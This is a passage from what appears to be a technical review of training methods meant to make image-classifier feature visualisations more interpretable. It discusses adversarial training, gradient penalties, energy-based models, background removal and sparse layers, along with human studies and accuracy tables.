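The visual effect extends beyond ResNets and classifiers with a fixed list of classes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied representation inversion to a robust version of CLIP. Different random starting points gave different images for the same target, some of them mirrored, but they kept its content. The same approach could also generate an image from a text description. As in the earlier work, these results show that the images are recognisable.

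Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images as people do, as such pictures might suggest. They used images that two robust networks classify differently. To make each image, they picked two networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator's latent codes for a picture that the first network would confidently assign to one class and the second network to the other. They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes for each image they saw.

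The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85–87% of the time. On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's answers 49–51% of the time. The four had to average 50%, because when two networks choose differently between two classes, exactly one of them matches the person's answer. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it doesn't measure how far from people they all are.

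A more informative result comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The test is deliberately hard, because the images had already confused two robust networks, but it still shows that robust networks share some mistakes that people don't make.

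Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on small images that is more relevant to feature visualisation, because it changed the pixels directly by gradient descent, without a generator. When the images were made so that a standard network and a robust one classified them differently, people's judgements tended to match the robust network's. When both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Robust networks therefore still have some meaningless directions. Gradient ascent on a single unit may avoid these directions, but optimising for a more unusual target can apparently still follow them.

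This is consistent with the forced-choice results, because a picture can help someone predict which photographs activate a unit even if the network misplaces the boundary between lions and race cars. But a clear picture of a lion is poor evidence that the network recognises lions by the same features as a person does, or sets the same limits on what counts as a lion.

### A picture of a different network

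The most basic objection to using adversarial training for interpretation is that it replaces the network someone wanted to understand. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* states that adversarial training fundamentally changes what a network represents.

Direct comparisons support this. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) trained networks whose structure makes it easy to see which parts are active for each image. In the adversarially trained networks, different classes used active paths that hardly overlapped, which kept an attack from switching on the paths of another class. The boundaries at which neurons switch on also lay farther from the data than in standard networks.

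In the 101-component example, both classifiers get every clean image right, but the standard one gets 1.5 of its margin of 2.5 from fine detail. A researcher who visualises the robust classifier to explain the standard one would therefore miss 60% of the evidence that the standard one uses. The static in the standard classifier's own picture is unreadable, but it reflects something that classifier depends on.

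This objection matters less if people will use the robust network itself, because the visualisations then describe the right network. They can then decide whether clearer visualisations and resistance to attack are worth the lost accuracy. Someone who only wants to audit an existing classifier doesn't have that choice. To use a robust network as a stand-in, they would need evidence that the two networks rely on the same features. Similar accuracy or similar answers on clean photographs wouldn't be enough.

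Robust features also have a more limited use that avoids the problem. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses features from a robust network to identify the kinds of image on which classification fails. For this purpose, a feature only has to describe a group of images in a way that people can understand. If a classifier often fails on photographs with a certain background, that is useful to know even if the classifier represents the background quite differently from the robust network. Finding out why it fails would still require looking inside the classifier.

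## Training the input gradient directly

Adversarial training affects the input gradient only indirectly, through the perturbed images the network learns from. Feature visualisation follows the input gradient at every step, so a more direct approach is to design the training objective around the gradient.

This training aims to produce perceptually aligned gradients, which are input gradients that look to a person like meaningful changes to the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term for different things. Some use it when a single gradient highlights the parts of a photograph that matter for its class, and others when following the gradient for many steps produces a recognisable image of the class, which is closer to feature visualisation. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned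 Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use the second test and judge the results by eye, as most researchers in this area do.

### Penalising large gradients

The simplest method adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ |∂L/∂x|²

The idea of penalising the length of the input gradient dates from 1992. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) revived it as a defence against adversarial examples. It is closely related to adversarial training. A small perturbation δ changes the loss L by about δ · ∂L/∂x, so the worst perturbation of L2 size ε raises the loss by about ε|∂L/∂x|. For small ε, adversarial training therefore also penalises the gradient's length.

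To update the weights, the program has to differentiate the penalty, which already contains a derivative. This slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while a one-step form of adversarial training roughly tripled it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many fonts (notMNIST). Judged by eye, the penalised networks had smoother and more sensible gradients than ordinary ones, and adversarial training helped only a little. Their adversarial training made each adversarial example in a single step and gave half the weight to clean images, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger adversarial training.

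They also ran a pilot study with 11 people, using images altered until a network mistook them for a chosen digit. For MNIST, participants thought the chosen digit was the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Participants were also less likely to find the penalised networks' mistakes unreasonable, but this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

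A network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without getting clearer gradients, because the loss of a confident network barely changes with the image. In the two-class version of the 101-component example, the classifier that uses fine detail has a squared gradient of 0.058, and the one that ignores it has 0.072. The penalty is therefore lower for the first classifier, even though 90% of its visualisation is static.

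The pilot study used a variant that replaces the true label in the penalty with equal probabilities for all classes, so confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. In the example, this penalty is 1.80 with fine detail and 0.05 without it. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the variant gave slightly less robustness and sometimes made training unstable.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a network f with its average output over noisy copies of the image:

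f̂(x) = E[ f(x + u) ]

Here u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. From the averaged class probabilities, one can calculate an L2 distance within which no perturbation changes the predicted class. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. Adding noise during training takes almost no extra computation, but the visualisation takes much more because nobody can compute the average exactly. Kaur and colleagues approximated its gradient with 20 noisy copies, so each step of the ascent needed 20 gradients.

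They maximised the average logit of a class, starting from photographs or from random images with the class's typical colours and correlations. The resulting images resembled the class, while an ordinary network gave grainy versions of the starting photograph. The images often lacked overall coherence, and one for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. With noise of σ = 0.25, the ascent tended to scatter features over the image, and with σ = 1.0 it tended to produce a single object. More noise also makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

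It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from training. Averaging gradients over noisy copies is also a technique for drawing visualisations, and Ghiasi and colleagues used it on vision transformers. In a partial comparison using CLIP, Ganz and Elad (2023, *CLIPAG*) found that smoothing the existing network made its gradients look somewhat more meaningful, but adversarial fine-tuning helped more. So averaging probably accounts for part of Kaur and colleagues' result.

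### Pulling the gradient towards a target

A penalty on the gradient's length doesn't specify where the gradient should point. Ganz and colleagues do specify this, by adding a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ Σ_k [ 1 − cos(∂S_k/∂x, g_k(x)) ]

S_k is the logit of class k, g_k(x) is a target direction for that class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient of S_k and g_k(x). The second term is zero when every gradient points exactly along its target, whatever the gradient's length.

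Nobody knows the correct targets for the input gradient. Ganz and colleagues tried four types, three of which point from the current image x towards a representative r_k of class k, so g_k(x) = r_k − x. The representative is one arbitrary training image from the class, the average image of the class, or the class's training image nearest to x.

The fourth type comes from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the score, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

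∂ log p(k|x)/∂x = ∂ log p(x|k)/∂x − ∂ log p(x)/∂x

The first term on the right makes x a more typical image of class k, and the second makes it a more typical image in general. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the change that makes class k more likely. Diffusion models estimate scores for noisy images, so the researcher must also choose a noise level. Too little noise makes the two scores almost identical, so their difference means nothing to a person, while too much gives a target that has little to do with the particular image.

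The method needs one input gradient per class for each training image, and the weight update has to differentiate through all of them. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Ganz and colleagues reduced the computation by using 10 random classes at each step.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives accuracies for networks trained with the diffusion targets and for networks trained adversarially with an L2 limit. The L2 attacks have size 0.5, and the L∞ attacks have size 8/255, or 4/255 for STL, a set of 96 × 96-pixel images.

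| Dataset and network | Training | Clean images | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| | Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Diffusion targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
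| | Diffusion targets | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | Adversarial | 55.0% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 74.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Diffusion targets | 55.9% | 29.3% | 8.2% |
| | Adversarial | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.0% |

The networks saw no perturbed images during training, yet they resisted attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks, and much better on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. The diffusion model brings in extra information, but this can't fully explain the STL result, because even the class-average targets gave 70.7% accuracy on clean images and 58.9% under the L2 attack.

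The robustness results are evidence that the new term affected much of the classifier's behaviour as well as the appearance of its gradients, because the training objective doesn't include attacks. Large changes made by following the gradient also produced recognisable features of the target class, even though the objective controls gradients only at the training images.

However, clear pictures from such a network are weaker evidence about what it learned from the photographs and labels. If the target points towards the average image of a class, a picture resembling that average may show only that training succeeded. The picture still correctly shows what raises the logit, but the researcher partly chose its content in advance.

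### Training the classifier as a generative model

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* takes a different approach, in which the classifier also learns how probable each image is. In this paper, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training therefore leaves the overall level of the logits free. They use this freedom to define a probability for each combination of image and class:

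p(x, k) = exp(S_k(x)) / Z

The constant Z, which nobody can compute, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the classes gives log p(x) = A(x) − log Z, where A(x) = log Σ_k exp(S_k(x)). The network becomes a joint energy-based model (JEM), and training minimises −log p(y|x) − log p(x). The first term is the usual loss. For the second, the program generates an image x̂ from the network itself and lowers

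A(x̂) − A(x)

This raises the score of the photograph and lowers the score of the generated image. To generate x̂, the program starts from an image saved from an earlier round, or from noise in 5% of cases, and repeats this step 20 times:

x̂ ← x̂ + α ∂A/∂x̂ + a little noise

This inner loop is almost the same as unregularised feature visualisation. If it finds static with a high score, the weight update lowers that score. Adversarial training is similar, but it searches only within a distance ε of a photograph, whereas this loop can start from noise and end anywhere.

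Each inner step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, so training with 20 of them takes roughly 20 times as much. Training on small images took about 36 hours on one graphics card, and runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes the instability to poor generated images. *JEM++* (2021) proposes changes to improve accuracy, stability and speed.

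The JEM was slightly less accurate than a standard network, classifying 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly compared with 95.8%. Most of this gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations. Removing it alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%. The JEM was much more robust than a standard network, though often less so than an adversarially trained one.

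The most relevant experiment started from noise and increased the probability of "car" until it exceeded 90%. The ordinary network gave unstructured noise, and a network adversarially trained with a small perturbation limit (ε = 0.5) gave unrealistic images with some structure. The JEM's images had visible features of cars. This comparison covers one class of small images, judged by eye. *Score-based Conditional Generation with Fewer Labeled Data by Self-calibrating Classifier Guidance* (2023) describes the images JEMs generate as worse than those from the best score-based models.

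A JEM contains its own image prior, which affects how to read its visualisations. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies these networks in connection with human alignment, notes that repeating the inner step from any starting image tends to move it towards images to which the model assigns higher probability. The class logit equals log p(x, k) plus a constant, so maximising it favours the most probable image of the class, including anything that usually accompanies the object. Maximising log p(k|x), which equals S_k(x) − A(x), does not favour images just because they look like typical photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues maximised p(k|x) in their "car" experiment.

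### Image-text models

Ganz and Elad gave CLIP aligned gradients through a light form of adversarial training, whose objective doesn't include the gradient. For each image and caption, they perturbed the image to match the caption less well, then trained the image encoder to match them anyway. They kept the text encoder fixed, which saves computation and helps keep training stable. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 1.5, which corresponds to a change of about 1/255 per pixel value. The short fine-tuning used eight graphics cards.

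They named the result CLIPAG and tested it in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves to raise CLIP's score for how well the drawing matches a text. They then checked whether two other CLIP models could pick the right text for each drawing from 100 texts.

| Network and drawing procedure | Correct, first judge | Correct, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no random transformations | 2% | 1% |
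| CLIPAG, no random transformations | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP, random transformations | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG, random transformations | 52% | 72% |

Random transformations improved the drawings more than retraining did, and the second judge found hardly any further benefit from retraining when the transformations were already used. Experiments without regularisers may therefore exaggerate how much retraining would help someone who already uses good regularisers. The drawings consist of curves, though, so the relative benefits could differ for images optimised pixel by pixel.

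### Why robustness and alignment go together

Aligned gradients appear even in networks with little robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, varied the L∞ limit during adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Training limit | Clean images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
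| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even with the smallest adversarial training limit, which didn't reduce accuracy, the gradients visibly matched the photographs. Large changes along the gradient turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer. A less subjective test used photographs of birds and checked whether a box drawn from the network's heat map overlapped the bird by more than half. It did for 60.4% of photographs with ordinary training, 77.9% with adversarial training at the smallest limit tested, and 69.9% at a limit four times as large. Strong adversarial training may therefore be unnecessary for producing clear gradients.

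Srinivas and colleagues explain the link by separating changes that keep an image looking like a natural image, such as making an ear slightly larger, from changes that don't, such as adding static. Natural images form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. The gradient g at an image splits into a part along this surface, g_on, and a part leading off it, g_off.

Small Gaussian noise with variance σ² per pixel value changes the output by about g · u, with a mean square of σ²|g|². If the noise is restricted to directions off the surface, the mean square is σ²|g_off|². The ratio of the two is

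|g_off|² / |g|²

This is also the share of the gradient's energy that points away from natural images. So, at least for small noise, being relatively robust to changes off the surface is the same property as having gradients along it. This result doesn't explain why training would produce that property.

Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient penalty into λ|g_on|² + λ|g_off|², where g_on is the part of the input gradient that lies along the manifold of natural images and g_off is the part that points off it. Reducing g_on makes it harder to tell the classes apart, but reducing g_off doesn't hurt classification of natural images, so training should reduce g_off first.

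The 101-component classifier shows how this works. An image of the first class has components (1, 0.05, 0.05, …), and an image of the second has the opposite signs. The classifier's weights split into two perpendicular parts:

(1, 0.3, 0.3, …) = (2, 0.1, 0.1, …) + (−1, 0.2, 0.2, …)

The first part is twice the image of the first class, and it supplies the entire margin of 2.5. The second part contributes −1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0. A penalty on the squared weights can remove the second part without changing the output for any clean image. The fine detail's share of the visualisation then falls from 90% to 20%, which is also its share in the example's natural images.

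Srinivas and colleagues tested their explanation on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. As they strengthened each one, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and so did accuracy. The gradients' similarity to a diffusion model's score rose up to an intermediate strength and then declined. Adversarial training on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels gave a similar rise and fall.

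Srinivas and colleagues conclude that weakly robust networks don't have aligned gradients, which seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues. The two groups may mostly be using the word "weak" differently. Aggarwal and colleagues' network with a limit of 1/255 kept its accuracy and gained some robustness, so it could already belong to the intermediate group that Srinivas and colleagues find best.

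An alternative explanation is that robust classifiers implicitly learn which images are probable. Grathwohl and colleagues support this idea by noting that the inner loop of adversarial training resembles that of their own training method. If this were the whole explanation, the gradients should show everything typical of photographs, including irrelevant backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues instead predict that they mainly show what distinguishes the classes. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. Both the standard and the robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network. This result favours their explanation, though only on one simple dataset.

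Srinivas and colleagues' measure of alignment fits this prediction less well, because the score they compare gradients with includes everything typical of a class's images, relevant or not. The difference of scores that Ganz and colleagues use would be a better reference. Srinivas and colleagues also used another network to make the comparison, so their results don't directly measure how people see the gradients. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that robust training leads to robustness off the surface.

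Ganz and colleagues found that training for alignment also produced robustness, so the link between the two works in both directions. A larger λ increased both. But alignment doesn't determine how robust a network is. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found aligned gradients in networks that label every pixel of an image, but says the exact reason for the link is still unclear.

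### From class scores to hidden units

These experiments visualise class scores or a match with a text, so they provide little evidence about the units inside the network. Good gradients for a class don't guarantee good gradients for the units that contribute to it, because the gradient of a logit is a weighted sum of the gradients of the penultimate-layer units. Suppose two units each have a weight of 1, and their gradients are "ear + static" and "ear − static". The static cancels in the logit's gradient, which shows only an ear. An objective computed only from the logit's gradient would not penalise the static, but visualising either unit could still produce it.

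A researcher could also apply a gradient penalty to hidden units, choosing a few at random at each step to limit the computation. The method of Ganz and colleagues is harder to extend to hidden units, because its targets depend on class labels and nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should respond to.

None of these experiments measures predictive value either. The 11 participants in the pilot study judged altered digits and did not predict how any unit would respond to new images. Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice task could test predictive value for hidden units in networks trained with each objective, using the same regularised drawing procedure for all of them. Including a network trained with a limit of 1/255 would be especially useful. If its synthesised images helped people as much as those from a strongly robust network, the benefit that Zimmermann and colleagues found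 would require little robustness and almost no loss of accuracy.

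## Changing the training images, and training for sparse or local features

Adversarial training and gradient penalties control how a classifier responds to small changes in its training photographs. A researcher can also change what the photographs show, or add a term to the training objective that acts directly on the network's weights or units.

### Removing the backgrounds

A classifier can learn to rely on what often surrounds an object, such as the arms that hold dumbbells. *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether removing these surroundings from the training photographs gives clearer visualisations. The experiments used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in 20 classes with maps of which pixels belong to each object.

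Nielsen and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks with identical settings. The first was trained on the original photographs, the second on photographs with every background pixel set to black, and the third on photographs with random noise in place of the background. The fourth was trained on a mixture, half with original backgrounds and half with black ones. Nielsen and colleagues then synthesised class images from all four networks, using the same strength of L2 penalty.

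| Training backgrounds | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on validation photographs | Class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.49% | 94.81% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black | 99.62% | 83.55% | Ears and eyes for "cat", an orange pot and green leaves for "potted plant" |
| Noise | 99.69% | 78.95% | Sharper edges for "cat" but no recognisable cat, and only noise for "TV monitor" |
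| Half original, half black | 99.95% | 88.84% | Recognisable objects with some of their surroundings |

This evidence is thin because Nielsen and colleagues judged only four classes by eye, with one network of each kind and no human participants. They accept that the result still needs to be confirmed with measurements. They also state in their conclusion that the new training methods improved accuracy, but this is true only for the training images. On the validation photographs, all three altered datasets lowered accuracy, and black backgrounds more than tripled the error rate.

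Nielsen and colleagues expected this drop because robust networks tend to be less accurate, but they report no attacks to test whether their networks were robust. A simpler explanation is that the validation photographs all had real backgrounds, which the network trained on black backgrounds had never seen. Some of the drop may also come from losing useful context. A network that never sees real backgrounds doesn't learn to ignore them, so they may still change its answers even though its picture of a cat has no surroundings.

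The black backgrounds may also have suited the drawing procedure, whose L2 penalty pulls every pixel towards zero. If zero means black there, as it does in the altered training images, the penalty fills the empty parts of the picture with the same background this network was trained on. The penalty does not help the network trained on the original photographs in this way.

The results with noise backgrounds fit this explanation. That network had as little context to learn from as the one trained on black backgrounds, so if context were the main reason for unreadable pictures, its pictures should have improved about as much, but they improved only slightly. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that noise makes the edges of the object harder to find. If so, black backgrounds may have helped partly by giving every object a sharp outline, as well as by removing distractions.

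A better experiment would paste each object onto the background of another randomly chosen photograph. This would teach the network to ignore backgrounds by breaking the link between objects and their usual surroundings, without adding large areas of black that match the L2 penalty.

The mixed dataset gives the most convincing result. Potted-plant pictures from the network trained on it included parts of a table or platform under the plants, while those from the network trained only on black backgrounds showed just pots and plants. An L2 penalty contains no information about tables, so this difference must come from the training images. Changing the images can therefore remove particular content from a class picture, though it is unclear whether it also removes static.

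Background removal needs an accurate map of every object, and Nielsen and colleagues couldn't find a program that made such maps reliably for all the datasets they tried. Another method changes how much each photograph counts during training, without altering any pixels. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) proposes giving more weight to correctly classified photographs when the network's explanations for them are inconsistent, and less when they are consistent.

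### Varied images and harder tasks

Hilton and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that networks develop interpretable features when their training data are diverse. Removing backgrounds makes the training images less varied, so the hypothesis suggests that it would make features harder to interpret. The hypothesis is plausible because a network trained on only a few kinds of scene can rely on details peculiar to those scenes, while training on varied images favours features that work more generally. It doesn't strictly conflict with the results on backgrounds, because Nielsen and colleagues visualised only class outputs, not the features inside the network.

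The closest evidence on image classifiers comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It counted a unit as a detector for a concept, such as "window", if the regions where the unit responded overlapped enough with the regions people had labelled with that concept. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more distinct detectors in their last convolutional layer than networks trained on ImageNet. A scene usually contains several objects, so detecting objects helps to classify it. But Places and ImageNet differ in their labels as well as their photographs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether diversity caused the difference.

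Bau and colleagues also compared AlexNet networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had none. Units seem to represent what the training task requires, so changing the labels may matter as much as changing the photographs.

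Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested the effect of the training task using a small subset of ImageNet. Some networks learned only to separate animals from objects, and others to name the individual class. For each unit in the penultimate layer, the researchers took the 50 photographs that activated it most and compared them using DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They measured clarity (how similar these photographs are to one another), polysemanticity (how different they are once sorted into clusters) and redundancy (how closely each unit resembles its nearest match among the others). The clarity and polysemanticity scores correlated well with crowd workers' judgements.

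The harder task generally made units clearer and less redundant, but also more polysemantic. A network that has to recognise more things may need to represent several of them with one unit. None of these experiments compares synthesised images from networks whose training photographs differ only in diversity. A proper test of the hypothesis would keep the classes and the number of photographs fixed and vary only how different the photographs are from one another.

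### The same accuracy with different units

A network can get clearer units without getting less accurate, at least in principle. Suppose one unit in a layer detects fur and another detects wheels. We can replace them with two new units:

u₁ = (fur + wheels)/√2

u₂ = (wheels − fur)/√2

The first new unit responds to both fur and wheels, but the pair contains the same information as before, and the next layer can recover "fur" as (u₁ − u₂)/√2. If we adjust the next layer to do this, the network gives each image the same answer as before.

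Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. The number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%. The rotated units can support the same predictions, so accuracy doesn't determine how interpretable the units are. The result also suggests that ordinary training already tends to produce interpretable units to some extent, since most rotations are worse.

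Other training choices also affected the detectors. Adding batch normalisation raised the AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling the activations makes it easier for training to rotate the units. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer to 768 gave many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but adding further units gave few new concepts.

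Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found something similar in very small artificial networks. They could make units respond to single features without increasing the loss, by changing which of several equally good solutions training found. More units per layer also helped, but required more computation. These networks didn't process images, so the result shows only that such solutions can exist.

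*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two classifiers for handwritten digits, each with a single layer of weights from 784 pixels to 10 classes. One was trained with the standard cross-entropy loss and the other with harmonic loss, which draws the weights for each class towards the centre of that class's images. Their test accuracies were 92.50% and 92.49%, respectively. Because each network has only one layer, we can display its weights as pictures without gradient ascent. The harmonic network's weights looked like digits and were almost exactly zero near the edges, where the pixels are mostly irrelevant. The cross-entropy network's weights were much harder to interpret.

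The ordinary network's training objective doesn't discourage weights on irrelevant background pixels. Harmonic loss removes these weights, but it also partly predetermines that the weights will resemble an average digit, much as training the gradient towards class averages does. It isn't clear that the benefit would extend to deeper networks and more varied images, because an average digit is recognisable but an average photograph of a dog would mostly be a blur.

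### Sparse final layers

Another approach leaves the units alone and reduces how many of them a person has to look at. In a ResNet-50, each ImageNet logit is a weighted sum of 2,048 penultimate-layer activations. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept all the earlier layers of a trained network and replaced only these weights, using a method called the elastic net. It chooses the weights β to minimise

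prediction error + λ [ (1 − α)/2 · Σ βᵢ² + α Σ |βᵢ| ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The sum of absolute values makes many weights exactly zero. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, a squared prediction error and α = 1, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0.

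An accurate ImageNet classifier needed only about 20 to 30 features per class. The table shows accuracy using all available features and using only the ten with the largest weights for each class.

| ResNet-50 | Original layer, all features | Original layer, ten features | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Robust | 61.2% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |

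Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the classifier's behaviour. In each of 1,000 tasks, participants saw visualisations of five features used for a class, along with their weights but not the class name. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the network would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

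This large improvement in predictive value comes from the sparse layer using fewer features, not from clearer visualisations. Both final layers use the same penultimate units, so the pictures of each unit are the same. Understanding five features helps a person predict a decision that depends on 20 features much more than one that depends on 2,048. For the original layer of the robust network, even the ten most important features give only 29.0% accuracy, so someone who understood five of them perfectly would still often guess wrong.

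Wong and colleagues used robust (adversarially trained) networks for the visualisations in their main text because visualisations of standard networks are often hard to make out. Sparse final layers and adversarial training therefore solve different problems, and a researcher can use both.

### Sparse activations and neighbouring units

To change the units themselves, the training objective has to act on them while the network is learning. Dreyer and colleagues tried this by penalising the activations in the penultimate layer:

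L = L_CE + (λ/k⁺) Σ |Zᵢ|

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, Zᵢ is the activation of unit i, and k⁺ is the number of active units. The penalty is the average size of the non-zero activations. This is an unusual way to encourage sparsity, because switching off a weak unit can raise the penalty. If two units have activations of 1.0 and 0.1, the average is 0.55, and switching off the weaker unit raises it to 1.0. Weak activations still reach zero during training because k⁺ changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so each training step pushes all the active units down by the same amount.

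In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on ResNet and VGG networks, the penalty almost always made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout, which switched off 40% of units at random during training, made units in VGG networks clearer but more redundant, and changed little in ResNets. One unit in a VGG network trained without dropout responded to both feathers and sunsets, while the most similar unit in the network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

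This is direct evidence that a training penalty can make units more consistent in a real image classifier. It covers only the penultimate layer, where a unit can become clearer by turning into a detector for one class. A person may learn little from a picture of such a unit beyond the class label. Dreyer and colleagues also used only photographs in their measures, because they considered synthesised images too unlike the training data. The effect on feature visualisation is therefore still unknown.

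Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested a different kind of penalty. They arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units:

L = L_CE + α Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|², over all pairs of neighbours i, j

This encourages units with similar functions to sit next to each other, somewhat as they do in the visual cortex. The researchers trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with three random starting points for each value of α.

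To measure the effect, they found the 16 units that a class activates most and copied their activations from a photograph of that class into the network while it processed a different photograph. Without the penalty, this changed the class's logit 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With α = 1, the ratio rose to 2.79, so the units that respond most to a class also had more influence on its logit. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

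But the individual units hardly changed. Ranka and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity as

(H_max − H)/H_max

where H is the entropy of the unit's activation across classes and H_max is the largest possible entropy. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them. It averaged 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. This measure can't detect every improvement, since a unit that responds only to stripes would score low if many classes have stripes. Still, the result shows that a penalty can reorganise a network in a way that helps researchers trace its decisions without making any single unit easier to draw.

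### Local features in six transformers

"Local" can also mean that a feature responds to a small region of an image, such as an eye, while a diffuse feature responds across much of the image. Colin and colleagues found that networks with more local features are easier for people to understand.

The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks trained on broad data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each network's final representation, and kept the features that mattered most when a simple classifier used that representation to label 559 ImageNet photographs.

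Participants saw a MACO visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responds in each. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in words.

To score a click, let p be the fraction of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same fraction for a pixel of average value. The localisability score is

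0.5 p/p_μ, if p is below p_μ

0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

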